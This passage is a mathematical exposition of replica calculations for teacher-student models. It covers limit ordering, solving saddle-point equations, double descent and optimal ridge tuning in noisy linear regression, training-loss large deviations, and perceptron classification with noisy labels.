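$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\kappa^2}\,(E_g+\sigma^2),$$

and one can estimate $\kappa$ from a single experiment by comparing training and test residuals. Canatar and colleagues derive the same expression. They define the training error with a factor ½ that their final formula lacks, so the formula applies to the plain mean of the squares.

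### The order of the limits

The identity for $\mathbb E\log Z$ requires $n\to0$ at fixed $N$, with $N\to\infty$ afterwards. The calculation reverses this order because the saddle-point method needs a large exponent, and the exponent here is $Nng$. If $n$ goes to zero first, the exponent is no longer large and the integrand has no sharp peak. For example, if the exponent is $-\tfrac12Nnx^2$, then $N=1000$ and $n=0.001$ give a Gaussian of width 1. Bordelon and colleagues insist on taking $N\to\infty$ first for this reason, although they warn that replica calculations generally take limits in whatever order is convenient. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, notes that the two limits are not guaranteed to commute.

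The noise average already required $\beta\to\infty$ to come after $n\to0$, and so does the expansion of the determinant. It used

$$\log\left(1+\frac{n\beta(q+\sigma^2)}{\kappa}\right)\approx\frac{n\beta(q+\sigma^2)}{\kappa},$$

which needs $n\beta$ to be small. Sending $\beta$ to infinity at fixed $n$ would bring back the imbalance between data and penalty that ruined the annealed average. Bartolucci and colleagues, who hold $n\beta$ fixed, have to keep the full logarithm, so their stationarity conditions depend on $n\beta$ and reduce to the ones above only as $n\beta\to0$.

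In the linear model, the remaining pair of limits, $N \to \infty$ and $\beta \to \infty$, can be taken in either order, because the thermal contribution to the error is at most $1/\beta$ for every $N$. This holds because the penalty $\tfrac12|w|^2$ bounds the eigenvalues of $A$.

### When a maximum becomes a minimum

$n$ replicas form $n(n-1)/2$ distinct pairs. This number is positive for $n\ge2$, zero for $n=1$, and negative for $n$ between 0 and 1, and it approaches $-n/2$ as $n\to0$. If every pair contributes the same term to the exponent, the sum of these terms therefore changes sign as $n$ decreases from 2 or more towards 0.

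Students without any data show the effect clearly. Fix the length of each error vector so that $Q_d=1$, and let all pairs have overlap $q$. The logarithm of the volume per weight is $\tfrac12\log\det Q$ up to a constant, and for small $q$

$$\tfrac12\log\det Q\approx-\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{q^2}{2}.$$

For two or more replicas, the maximum is at $q=0$, as expected, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For small $n$, the full expression is $\frac n2\big[\log(1-q)+\frac q{1-q}\big]\approx\frac n4q^2$ near $q=0$, so the correct solution is still $q=0$ but is now a minimum. A program that maximises the exponent would move towards $q=1$, where the expression diverges.

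In the linear model the situation is stranger still. Eliminating the conjugate variables and taking $\beta\to\infty$ leaves a function of $q$ and $\delta=\beta(Q_d-q)$ whose stationary value is the minimum energy per weight:

$$f(q,\delta)=\frac{\alpha(q+\sigma^2)}{2(\lambda+\delta)}+\frac12\left[1+q-\delta-\frac q\delta\right].$$

This is linear in $q$ for any fixed $\delta$, so it has no maximum or minimum in that direction. Setting its derivatives with respect to $q$ and $\delta$ to zero gives the equations for $\kappa$ and $q$, respectively. In every case, the safe procedure is to solve for zero derivatives rather than use a minimiser.

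The value at the stationary point is $\frac\alpha2\big[\frac{\sigma^2}\kappa+\frac1{\kappa+\alpha}\big]$. To check this, we multiply it by $\lambda$, which undoes the factor $1/\lambda$ in the energy, and let $\lambda\to0$ with $\alpha>1$. This gives $\sigma^2(\alpha-1)/2$, which for $\sigma^2=1$ is the typical training loss $\xi_\ast$ quoted earlier from Bartolucci and colleagues.

### Signs and contours of the conjugate variables

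At the saddle point the off-diagonal conjugate variable is negative here, $\hat q=-B$ with $B=\alpha\beta^2(q+\sigma^2)/\kappa^2$. Other conventions give it another sign, size or phase.

| Convention | Term in the exponent | Off-diagonal value at the saddle point |
|---|---|---|
| Used here | $\tfrac N2\sum_{a,b}\hat Q_{ab}Q_{ab}$ | $-B$ |
| Bartolucci and colleagues | $N\sum_{a,b}\hat Q_{ab}Q_{ab}$ | $-B/2$ |
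| Canatar and colleagues | $-P\sum_{a\ge b}\hat Q_{ab}Q_{ab}$ | $B/\alpha$ |
| Bordelon and colleagues | $iN\sum_{a,b}\hat Q_{ab}Q_{ab}$ | $iB/2$ |

With an explicit $i$ in the exponent, the integral runs over real values and the saddle point is imaginary. Many authors then substitute a new variable for $-i\hat Q$ to make it real, which *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* calls a Wick rotation. Loureiro and colleagues also put a factor $-\tfrac12$ into the diagonal conjugate variable but not into the off-diagonal one. None of these choices affects the overlaps. The signs can be checked quickly by confirming that the effective noise in the one-variable problem has positive variance. In the convention used here this means $-\hat q>0$, and the same requirement explains the $\sqrt{-2\hat q_0}$ in the formulas of Bartolucci and colleagues.

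### Iterating the equations

Few models allow a closed solution. Suppose we replace the ridge penalty $\tfrac12w^2$ by $c|w|$, the lasso penalty. The one-variable problem keeps its first term, and its solution sets a weight exactly to zero unless the noisy value $w_i^\ast+z\sqrt{(q+\sigma^2)/\alpha}$ exceeds $c\kappa/\alpha$ in size. If $\varphi$ is the fraction of weights that are not zero, the equation for $\kappa$ becomes

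$$\kappa=\lambda+\frac{\varphi\kappa}{\alpha}.$$

But $\varphi$ depends on both $\kappa$ and $q$ through Gaussian integrals, so the two equations are now coupled, and Bartolucci and colleagues solve them numerically.

The usual numerical method starts from a guess, inserts it into the right-hand sides, and repeats with the result. The ridge equation shows how this behaves. For $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, starting at $\kappa=1$, the iteration gives 1.0909, 1.0984 and 1.0990, which is already correct to four decimals. Near the solution each step multiplies the remaining error by

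$$\gamma=\frac{\alpha}{(\kappa+\alpha)^2},$$

which is 0.08 in this case. For $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$ it is 0.98, and gaining six digits takes about 700 steps. The iteration for $q$ converges at the same rate. Since $E_g=(\kappa^2+\sigma^2\alpha)/\big((\kappa+\alpha)^2(1-\gamma)\big)$, it is slow just where the error is most sensitive to label noise.

Slow convergence also makes stopping rules unreliable. Scardecchia iterates two overlap parameters in a model of a recurrent network and stops when the relative change falls below $10^{-6}$. With $\gamma=0.98$, the remaining error would be about fifty times the last change. Scardecchia also damps the iteration, moving the parameters only part of the way to their new values. Damping prevents oscillations without altering the solution, but it makes each change smaller, so the stopping threshold has to be smaller too.

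Classification needs more equations, because the teacher's output no longer combines with the student's into a single residual. Huang and Yang (2020), in *Large scale analysis of generalization error in learning*, derive six coupled equations for a family of linear classifiers that includes support vector machines and logistic regression. Three of them give the conjugate variables in terms of the overlaps and three give the overlaps in terms of the conjugate variables, so one can alternate between the two groups. Inside the first group is another minimisation. For squared loss, adding an example to the training set shrank its residual by $\lambda/\kappa$. For a general loss $\ell(u)$ the corresponding step is

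$$\arg\min_u\Big[\ell(u)+\frac{(u-a)^2}{2\delta}\Big],$$

where $a$ is the output before the student has seen the example and $\delta=\beta(Q_d-q)$. Mathematicians call this the proximal operator. It has an explicit formula for the support vector machine, while logistic regression requires a few steps of Newton's method for every value of $a$ in the Gaussian average. Huang and Yang find that the results match simulations with a few hundred weights and examples.

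The equations have firmer support than the replica derivation alone provides. *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models* (2020) proves a set of fixed-point equations for convex losses and penalties, under additional regularity conditions, and shows that they are the stationarity conditions of the replica-symmetric free energy. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* points out that the saddle-point equations are the state evolution equations without the time index. State evolution tracks the error of a message-passing algorithm from one step to the next, so if the saddle-point equations are updated in the algorithm's order, the intermediate values predict the algorithm's error at each step.

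### Several solutions

For a convex energy, only one solution remains after we discard those with negative variances. A non-convex energy can leave several, each describing a separate region of weight space. For a given training set, $Z$ is the sum of the contributions from these regions. The largest contribution dominates when $N$ is large, so the solution with the lowest free energy describes the typical student. This rule does not conflict with the change of sign at small $n$, because it compares different solutions, while the change of sign concerns the shape of the exponent around a single solution.

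Before comparing free energies, one must remove impossible solutions. Bordelon and colleagues give an example outside regression, in which a symmetric random matrix contains a hidden direction $u$ with signal strength $s$, and the task is to recover $u$ from the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue. The replica-symmetric equations have two solutions. The first gives a largest eigenvalue of $s+1/s$ and a squared overlap with $u$ of $1-1/s^2$, and the second gives 2 and 0. The free energy is minus the eigenvalue, and $s+1/s$ is never below 2, so choosing the lowest free energy would always favor the first solution. At $s=\tfrac12$, that solution has an eigenvalue of 2.5 and a squared overlap of $-3$, which is impossible. Bordelon and colleagues rule it out for $s<1$ because $s+1/s$ decreases with $s$ there, whereas the largest eigenvalue cannot fall as the signal gets stronger. The correct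 answer is therefore the second solution below $s=1$ and the first above it.

When a perceptron with weights $\pm1$ learns without noise from a teacher of the same kind, there are two possible solutions. In the first, the student is identical to the teacher. In the second, it is one of exponentially many other weight vectors that fit all the labels. Both have zero energy, so their free energies differ only through the number of weight vectors they represent. The second has the lower free energy as long as that number is exponentially large. Scardecchia gives the crossing point as $\alpha\approx1.245$, beyond which the teacher is the only typical solution. An iteration that starts from a small overlap with the teacher can still converge to the second solution beyond this point. One should therefore start it from both small and large overlaps and compare the free energies of the results.

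## What the formula predicts for noisy linear regression

When the ridge parameter is very small, the error formula splits into two simple branches. As $\lambda\to0$, $\kappa$ tends to $1-\alpha$ below $\alpha=1$ and to zero above it, so

$$E_g=\begin{cases}1-\alpha+\dfrac{\sigma^2\alpha}{1-\alpha}, & \alpha<1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\alpha-1}, & \alpha>1.\end{cases}$$

Without noise, the student's error falls steadily and is zero from $\alpha=1$ onwards. With any noise, the error goes to infinity as $\alpha$ approaches 1 from either side. When $\sigma^2=0.1$, meaning the noise has a tenth of the variance of the clean output, the error falls from 1 to 0.53 at $\alpha=0.68$, then climbs back to 1 by $\alpha=0.9$. More data therefore makes the student worse between $\alpha=0.68$ and $\alpha=1$. Past the peak, the error falls to 1 at $\alpha=1.1$ and 0.1 at $\alpha=2$. The minimum for $\alpha<1$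 is at $\alpha=1-\sigma$, so for $\sigma>1$ the error rises from the first examples.

### Fitted noise at α = 1

With as many examples as weights ($\alpha=1$), exactly one set of student weights reproduces every label, including the errors. These weights are $X^{-1}y$, which differ from the teacher's by $X^{-1}\varepsilon$. The inputs barely constrain some directions in weight space, and fitting a small label error along those directions requires a large change in the weights. In a direction where $X^{\mathsf T}X$ has eigenvalue $e$, the noise adds $\sigma^2/e$ to the squared weight error. The non-zero eigenvalues lie between $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ and $(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2$, and the lower edge reaches zero only at $\alpha=1$. When there are many more examples than weights, the data constrain every direction well, and when there are far fewer, the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other,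 so small changes in the weights are enough to fit the noise.

For Gaussian inputs and no penalty, the average error at finite size is exactly $\sigma^2N/(P-N-1)$ when $P>N+1$. With 800 weights, 880 examples and $\sigma^2=0.1$, this is 1.013, compared with 1.000 from the formula for infinite size. At $P=N$ the average over training sets is infinite for any $N$. The smallest eigenvalue is then typically of order $1/N^2$, so a typical student's error is of order $\sigma^2N$ and varies widely between training sets. Because the error is not self-averaging, a formula for its mean cannot describe a single training set.

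The training loss also has a kink at $\alpha=1$. Measured as half the squared misfit per weight, it is zero below that point and $\sigma^2(\alpha-1)/2$ above it. Bordelon and colleagues call this kink a first-order phase transition because the slope of the free energy jumps.

Label noise alone causes the peak, although the student also varies between training sets when the labels are clean. For $\alpha<1$ and $\lambda\to0$, the student trained on clean labels is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space that the inputs span. Its average over training sets is $\alpha w^\ast$ and its mean squared length is $\alpha N$. The error is therefore the sum of the average student's error, $(1-\alpha)^2$, and the variance, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The variance is greatest at $\alpha=\tfrac12$, where it makes up half the error, and vanishes at $\alpha=1$. Canatar and colleagues measured the two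 parts separately in simulations with $\sigma^2=0.2$ and found that only the variance diverges.

### What a finite ridge parameter changes

At $\alpha=1$ the formulas reduce to $\kappa=\tfrac12\big(\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4\lambda}\big)$ and $E_g=(\kappa^2+\sigma^2)/(\kappa^2+2\kappa)$. For $\sigma^2=0.1$ they give:

| $\lambda$ | $\kappa$ | Label-noise part of $E_g$ | Rest of $E_g$ | $E_g$ | Mean squared misfit on training labels |
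|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 4.950 | 0.005 | 4.955 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.452 | 0.050 | 0.502 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.114 | 0.156 | 0.270 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.017 | 0.447 | 0.464 | 0.216 |

The last column uses the training-error formula from the previous section. A student identical to the teacher would have a misfit of 0.1, the variance of the noise. The students in the first two rows fit the labels far more closely than that, and nearly all of their error comes from fitting noise. In the last row, the penalty suppresses the noise but also shrinks the teacher's signal. For small $\lambda$, the noise part of the error is about $\sigma^2/2\sqrt\lambda$ and the rest is about $\sqrt\lambda/2$, so choosing $\lambda$ ten times too small raises the error roughly as much as choosing it ten times too large.

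Away from $\alpha=1$ the choice matters less. These are the values of $E_g$ at the same noise level:

| $\alpha$ | $\lambda\to0$ | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.574 | 0.685 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.502 | 0.270 | 0.464 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.084 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0110 | 0.0195 |

A positive $\lambda$ makes the peak finite and moves it. The label-noise part is greatest at $\alpha=1+\lambda$, where it equals $\sigma^2/\big[2\big(\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda(1+\lambda)}\big)\big]$. The rest of the error falls with $\alpha$, so the total error peaks at a slightly smaller $\alpha$. For $\lambda=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, little of the peak is left. The error falls to 0.483 at $\alpha=0.78$, rises to 0.510 at $\alpha=0.96$, and falls for all larger $\alpha$.

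Weaker noise would remove even this bump. Canatar and colleagues derive the noise level above which the learning curve has a peak. It is 0.077 for $\lambda=0.01$, 0.57 for $\lambda=0.1$, and $2\lambda+1$ for $\lambda\ge1$. Their closed expression for $\lambda<1$ contains an arctangent whose value lies between 0 and $\pi$. A calculator returns the wrong value for $\lambda$ below about 0.05, which would put the threshold for $\lambda=0.01$ at 0.017.

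With a large amount of data $\kappa$ tends to $\lambda$, and the error formula becomes

$$E_g\approx\frac{\lambda^2}{\alpha^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}.$$

The first term is the remaining effect of the penalty, and the second is the effect of the noise. They are equal at $\alpha=\lambda^2/\sigma^2$, which is 10 for $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$. The approximation gives 0.020 there, close to the 0.0195 in the table. Bordelon and colleagues give the same two rates. They print the weight penalty in $Z$ with the wrong sign, which would favour large weights, but their final error formula is correct.

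### Why λ = σ² is the best choice

In both tables $\lambda=0.1$ gives the lowest error in every row, and 0.1 is also the noise variance. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, explain this one direction at a time. Along an eigenvector of $X^{\mathsf T}X$ with eigenvalue $e$, the trained student's weight error has two sources. The penalty shrinks the teacher's component by the factor $e/(\lambda+e)$, and the noise adds a random amount of variance $\sigma^2e/(\lambda+e)^2$. The teacher's squared component is 1 on average, so the mean squared error in this direction is

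$$\frac{\lambda^2+\sigma^2e}{(\lambda+e)^2},\qquad\text{with derivative}\qquad \frac{2e(\lambda-\sigma^2)}{(\lambda+e)^3}$$

with respect to $\lambda$. For any $e>0$ the error falls until $\lambda=\sigma^2$ and rises afterwards. Directions with $e=0$ contribute 1 whatever $\lambda$ is. The best $\lambda$ is therefore the same for every direction and every number of examples. Krogh and Hertz note that their 1992 paper on noise in the linear perceptron had found this value for one particular set of eigenvalues, and that the argument holds for any other.

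Ridge regression with this $\lambda$ is also hard to beat. In the Bayesian case described earlier, with Gaussian noise and Gaussian teacher weights, the trained student is the posterior mean, which has the lowest possible average squared error. For a teacher of fixed length, *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension* (2016) proves that, as the numbers of weights and examples grow, no other method achieves a lower worst-case error over all directions of the teacher. For correlated inputs, *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) shows that tuned ridge regression remains optimal, among methods that rescale each eigendirection by a continuous function of its eigenvalue, only if the teacher's weight is spread evenly over the directions in which the inputs vary.

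At $\lambda=\sigma^2$ the error is $\kappa/(\kappa+\alpha)$, as found in the previous section. It decreases steadily with $\alpha$, so the peak disappears. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) proves that the error with optimal tuning always falls with more examples per weight. The proof also covers correlated inputs and test inputs with a different covariance from the training inputs.

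The optimal value depends on how the model is scaled. Many statisticians divide $X^{\mathsf T}X$ by the number of examples, so their optimal parameter is $\sigma^2/\alpha$, which appears to depend on the amount of data. Software usually takes inputs of variance 1 and does not divide by $\sqrt N$, so the parameter to enter is $\lambda N$, which Bartolucci and colleagues used in their simulations. For the lasso, the factor is $\sqrt N$ instead of $N$.

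Krogh and Hertz extend the argument to nonlinear networks by expanding around a good solution, an approximation that is valid only for small label errors. They also tried a weight penalty on a network of about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words. The penalty clearly reduced the squared error on new words and reduced the number of wrong sounds by a smaller proportion.

### The same curve without replicas

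The sum over directions also gives an independent check of the whole formula. Write

$$G(\lambda)=\frac1N\operatorname{tr}\,(X^{\mathsf T}X+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Since $\lambda^2+\sigma^2e=\sigma^2(\lambda+e)+\lambda(\lambda-\sigma^2)$, averaging the error over all directions gives

$$E_g=\sigma^2G+\lambda(\sigma^2-\lambda)\frac{dG}{d\lambda}.$$

This holds for any inputs if we average over the noise and the teacher's direction. The derivative of the right-hand side is proportional to $\sigma^2-\lambda$, so this expression also gives the optimal value $\lambda=\sigma^2$.

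It remains to find $G$ for large random $X$. Let $R=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The trace of $R(X^{\mathsf T}X+\lambda I)$ is $N$, so

$$N=\lambda\operatorname{tr}R+\sum_\mu x^\mu\cdot Rx^\mu .$$

Each input $x^\mu$ is itself part of $R$. Removing it from the training set turns $R$ into a matrix $R_\mu$ that is independent of $x^\mu$, and the Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of a slightly changed matrix gives

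$$x^\mu\cdot Rx^\mu=\frac{g}{1+g},\qquad g=x^\mu\cdot R_\mu x^\mu .$$

For large $N$, $g$ is close to $\operatorname{tr}R_\mu/N$, which is close to $G$. Dividing by $N$ leaves

$$1=\lambda G+\frac{\alpha G}{1+G}.$$

With $\kappa=\lambda(1+G)$ this becomes $\kappa=\lambda+\kappa/(\kappa+\alpha)$, the equation that the replica calculation produced. Inserting $G$ and its derivative into the expression for $E_g$ gives the replica formula exactly. For example, $\alpha=\lambda=1$ gives $G=0.618$ and $dG/d\lambda=-0.447$. For $\sigma^2=0.1$ the error is $0.062+0.402=0.464$, as in the first table.

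Random matrix theory makes these approximations rigorous. The Marchenko–Pastur theorem gives the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues, and $G$ is the average of $1/(\lambda+e)$ over that distribution. Dobriban and Wager prove the error formula this way in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015). Their version has an extra constant because they test the student on noisy labels.

This route is also older. Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson (1989) found the transition at $P=N$ in *Phase Transitions in Simple Learning*, and Bordelon and colleagues credit them with the first study of the model. A year later Krogh and Hertz used the eigenvalue distribution to obtain the noise-free error, which is $1-\alpha$ below the transition and zero above it. *Learning in Large Linear Perceptrons* attributes the formula for $E_g$ in terms of $G$ to their 1992 paper. Statisticians and computer scientists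 later called such curves double descent, because the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The name originally referred to curves that vary the number of weights and keep the number of examples fixed. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Opper and co-workers gave the first theoretical results.

### Comparison with simulations

Canatar and colleagues trained linear students with 800 weights on Gaussian inputs and averaged over 15 training sets. They first varied the noise with $\lambda=0$, then varied $\lambda$ with clean labels and with noisy labels. Bordelon and colleagues reproduce these experiments and describe the replica predictions as accurate. Bartolucci and colleagues used 400 examples with noise of variance 1 and varied the number of weights. They report excellent agreement with the predictions for unpenalized least squares, ridge regression with $\lambda=0.5$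 and the lasso. At 300 weights, the formula predicts an error of 3 without a penalty and 0.59 with the ridge penalty.

### How the training loss varies between training sets

The mean error does not determine how much the error for an individual training set can deviate from it. For the training loss, Bartolucci and colleagues obtain the full distribution from the same replica calculation by keeping $n\beta$ fixed. Their paper uses $P$ for the number of weights and $N$ for the number of examples, the reverse of the notation here, so their ratio $r=P/N$ is $1/\alpha$.

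Let $\mathcal E$ be the minimum of $\tfrac12\sum_\mu(y^\mu-w\cdot x^\mu)^2+\tfrac\lambda2|w|^2$, which is $\lambda$ times the minimum of $H$. With $s=n\beta/\lambda$ fixed as $\beta\to\infty$, $Z^n$ tends to $e^{-s\mathcal E}$, and its average defines a function $\Phi$ through

$$\mathbb E\,e^{-s\mathcal E}\approx e^{-N\Phi(s)} .$$

The slope of $\Phi$ at $s=0$ is the mean loss per weight, and higher derivatives give the variance and the other cumulants. The chance that $\mathcal E/N$ takes the value $\xi$ falls off as $e^{-N\psi(\xi)}$, where the rate function $\psi(\xi)$ is the maximum of $\Phi(s)-s\xi$ over $s$.

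For least squares with $\alpha>1$, the stationarity conditions have the solution

$$\Phi(s)=\frac{\alpha-1}{2}\log(1+\sigma^2s),\qquad \psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[\xi-\xi_\ast-\xi_\ast\log\frac{\xi}{\xi_\ast}\Big],\qquad \xi_\ast=\frac{\sigma^2(\alpha-1)}2 ,$$

which extends the rate function quoted in the first section to any noise level. An exact argument confirms it. The residuals of a least-squares fit are the part of the noise that no choice of weights can reproduce, namely its projection onto a space of $P-N$ dimensions. Hence $2\mathcal E/\sigma^2$ is a sum of $P-N$ squared standard Gaussian numbers, which has a chi-squared distribution, and

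$$\mathbb E\,e^{-s\mathcal E}=(1+\sigma^2s)^{-(P-N)/2}$$

at every size. The replica method, including its continuation to non-integer $n$, gives the correct answer for rare training sets as well as typical ones.

In this solution the overlap $q$, which is the student's generalisation error, does not depend on $s$, because the part of the noise that the student fits is independent of the part left in the residuals. A training set with an unusually low loss therefore produces a student with a typical generalisation error.

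A Gaussian approximation around the typical loss has the right mean and variance but fails in the tails. Bartolucci and colleagues tested least squares on 1.1 billion simulated training sets with 300 weights, 400 examples and $\sigma^2=1$. At this size the exact chi-squared distribution has 100 degrees of freedom and gives the following probabilities:

| Training loss | Exact probability | Gaussian approximation |
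|---|---|---|
| At most half the typical value | $7\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ |
| At least 1.5 times the typical value | $9\times10^{-4}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ |
| At least twice the typical value | $1\times10^{-8}$ | $8\times10^{-13}$ |

The Gaussian approximation overestimates the probability of very good fits and underestimates that of very bad ones. Losses of twice the typical value should occur about 13 times in 1.1 billion training sets, but the approximation predicts practically none. The simulated rate function follows the replica curve and clearly departs from the Gaussian one on both sides of the typical loss. The probability of 0.009 quoted in the first section for 1.5 times the typical loss is about ten times too large, because it includes only the factor $e^{-N\psi}$ and omits a prefactor that changes slowly with $N$.

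With a penalty, the teacher's weights also affect the loss. For ridge regression at $\alpha=2.38$ and $\lambda=0.5$, Bartolucci and colleagues simulated students with 50, 150 and 300 weights. The three estimated rate functions fall on the predicted curve. The remaining deviation shrinks as the students get larger, even though the number of training sets falls from 390 million to 2.8 million, so it comes from the students' finite size, not from sampling. They predict a typical loss per weight of 0.9991, which equals the minimum energy from the previous section multiplied by $\lambda$.

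If the teacher's weights are independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1, ridge regression also has a solution without replicas. For fixed inputs the labels are then Gaussian with covariance $XX^{\mathsf T}+\sigma^2I$, and $\mathcal E=\tfrac\lambda2\,y^{\mathsf T}(XX^{\mathsf T}+\lambda I)^{-1}y$. In the eigenbasis of $XX^{\mathsf T}$ this is a sum of independent terms $\tfrac12h(e)z^2$, with $z$ a standard Gaussian number and

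$$h(e)=\frac{\lambda(\sigma^2+e)}{\lambda+e}.$$

Averaging over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution reproduces the replica result for $\Phi$. At the optimal $\lambda=\sigma^2$, every $h(e)$ equals $\sigma^2$, so the distribution of $2\mathcal E/\sigma^2$ does not depend on the inputs. It is chi-squared with $P$ degrees of freedom.

For other teachers the replica calculation is still necessary, and it works only if very large teacher weights are rare enough. The upper tail of the ridge loss involves averages of $e^{cw^{\ast2}}$ over the distribution of a single teacher weight $w^\ast$, for positive constants $c$. If these averages are infinite, one or a few huge teacher weights can produce an exceptional loss, and the probability of such a loss may fall more slowly than exponentially in $N$. For the lasso, only averages of $e^{c|w^\ast|}$ must be finite, because its penalty grows more slowly.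 Least squares has no such restriction because its loss does not depend on the teacher.

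## Classification with noisy labels

In classification the output is the sign of $w\cdot x$, so the student-teacher overlap needs its own variable, as it does for any loss other than squared error. The average over a student's output is also no longer a Gaussian integral that can be evaluated explicitly, so the final equations need numerical integration, although the steps of the calculation stay the same.

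### The teacher perceptron and its errors

A perceptron with weights $w$ gives the class $\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x)$. Let the teacher be a perceptron with weights $w^\ast$, and let $h_0=w^\ast\cdot x$ be its output before the sign, which has variance 1. Two kinds of label noise are common:

$$y=\operatorname{sign}(h_0+\varepsilon)\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(h_0)&\text{with probability }1-p,\\-\operatorname{sign}(h_0)&\text{with probability }p.\end{cases}$$

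The first noise model adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ before the threshold. The second flips a fixed fraction of the labels. Gaussian noise with $\sigma^2=0.106$ makes 10% of the labels wrong, as flipping 10% of them would, but its errors are concentrated near the teacher's boundary. The chance of a wrong label is 38% at $|h_0|=0.1$ and 0.1% at $|h_0|=1$.

The generalisation error $E_g$ is now the probability that student and noise-free teacher disagree on a new input. It depends only on the normalised overlap

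$$R=\frac{w\cdot w^\ast}{|w|\,|w^\ast|}=\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. Both signs depend only on the part of $x$ that lies in the plane of $w$ and $w^\ast$. For Gaussian inputs the direction of this part is uniform on the circle. The two class boundaries are lines in the plane that cross at angle $\theta$, and the outputs differ in two opposite wedges of that angle. The wedges cover a fraction $2\theta/2\pi$ of the circle, so

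$$E_g=\frac1\pi\arccos R .$$

An untrained student has $R=0$ and $E_g=\tfrac12$. The test error against noisy labels is $p+(1-2p)E_g$ when labels are flipped with probability $p$, and $\frac1\pi\arccos(\nu R)$ for Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with $\nu=1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$.

### The replica-symmetric free energy

The student's output is a sign, which does not depend on the length of $w$, so we fix $|w|^2=N$. The energy is the number of training labels that the student gets wrong. In this section $q$ is the overlap $w^a\cdot w^b/N$ between the weights of two different replicas, whereas in the linear model it was the overlap between their errors.

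Under replica symmetry the outputs of the replicas on one example are $h_a=\sqrt q\,z+\sqrt{1-q}\,v_a$. The standard Gaussian number $z$ is common to all replicas and the $v_a$ are independent. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$. Given $z$, the training label is $+1$ with probability

$$P_+(z)=p+(1-2p)\,\Phi\Big(\frac{Rz}{\sqrt{q-R^2}}\Big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad P_+(z)=\Phi\Big(\frac{\nu Rz}{\sqrt{q-\nu^2R^2}}\Big)$$

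for flipped labels and Gaussian noise respectively. The $v_a$ can then be averaged separately, and the limit $n\to0$ turns the $n$-th power of that average into a logarithm. Up to a constant, the stationary value over $q$ and $R$ of the following expression is $\frac1N\mathbb E\log Z$:

$$\frac12\left[\log(1-q)+\frac{q-R^2}{1-q}\right]+2\alpha\,\mathbb E_z\,P_+(z)\log\left[e^{-\beta}+(1-e^{-\beta})\,\Phi\Big(z\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\Big)\right].$$

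The first term is the logarithm, per weight, of the volume of students with the given overlaps. Without data, its stationary value for fixed $R$ is $\frac12\log(1-R^2)$, at $q=R^2$, so students close to the teacher are exponentially rare. The second term measures the fit to the data. For an example with label $+1$, the argument of its logarithm is the average of a factor that is 1 if the student reproduces the label and $e^{-\beta}$ if it does not. Examples with label $-1$ contribute the same amount, which gives the factor 2.

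Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, derives this expression for an arbitrary factor per example and notes that one must minimise over $q$ but maximise over $R$. The minimum over $q$ is another case of the sign change at small $n$. $R$ is maximised as usual because it involves only a single student.

### Hinge, logistic and squared loss

In practice one trains a classifier by minimising a smoother loss. Let the energy be $\sum_\mu\ell(y^\mu,w\cdot x^\mu)+\frac12|w|^2$. The length of $w$ is now free, so we need both $q$ and $m=w\cdot w^\ast/N$, with $R=m/\sqrt q$ once $\beta\to\infty$. The average factor for one example is

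$$\mathbb E_v\,e^{-\beta\ell(y,\,\sqrt q z+\sqrt{\delta/\beta}\,v)}\;\propto\;\int du\;\exp\Big(-\beta\Big[\ell(y,u)+\frac{(u-\sqrt q\,z)^2}{2\delta}\Big]\Big),$$

where $\delta=\beta(Q_d-q)$ stays finite. As $\beta\to\infty$ the smallest value of the bracket dominates the integral. The minimum energy per weight is therefore the stationary value of

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\min_u\Big[\ell(y,u)+\frac{(u-\sqrt q\,z)^2}{2\delta}\Big]+\frac q2-\frac{q-m^2}{2\delta}$$

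over $q$, $m$ and $\delta$. The average is over $z$ and $y$, with $m$ in place of $R$ in $P_+$. For squared loss and a linear teacher the minimisation is elementary, and the expression reduces to the one found earlier for ridge regression.

The minimisation over $u$ is the proximal step met earlier, which takes the output $\sqrt q\,z$ to its value after training on the example. For the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yu)$, used in support vector machines, let $s=y\sqrt q\,z$. If $s>1$, the example is classified correctly with enough margin, and training leaves its output unchanged. If $1-\delta<s<1$, training moves $yu$ to exactly 1. If $s<1-\delta$, training increases $yu$ by only $\delta$, so a wrong label has limited influence. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yu})$ gives a smooth version of this update, with $u$ solving $u=\sqrt q\,z+\delta y/(1+e^{yu})$.

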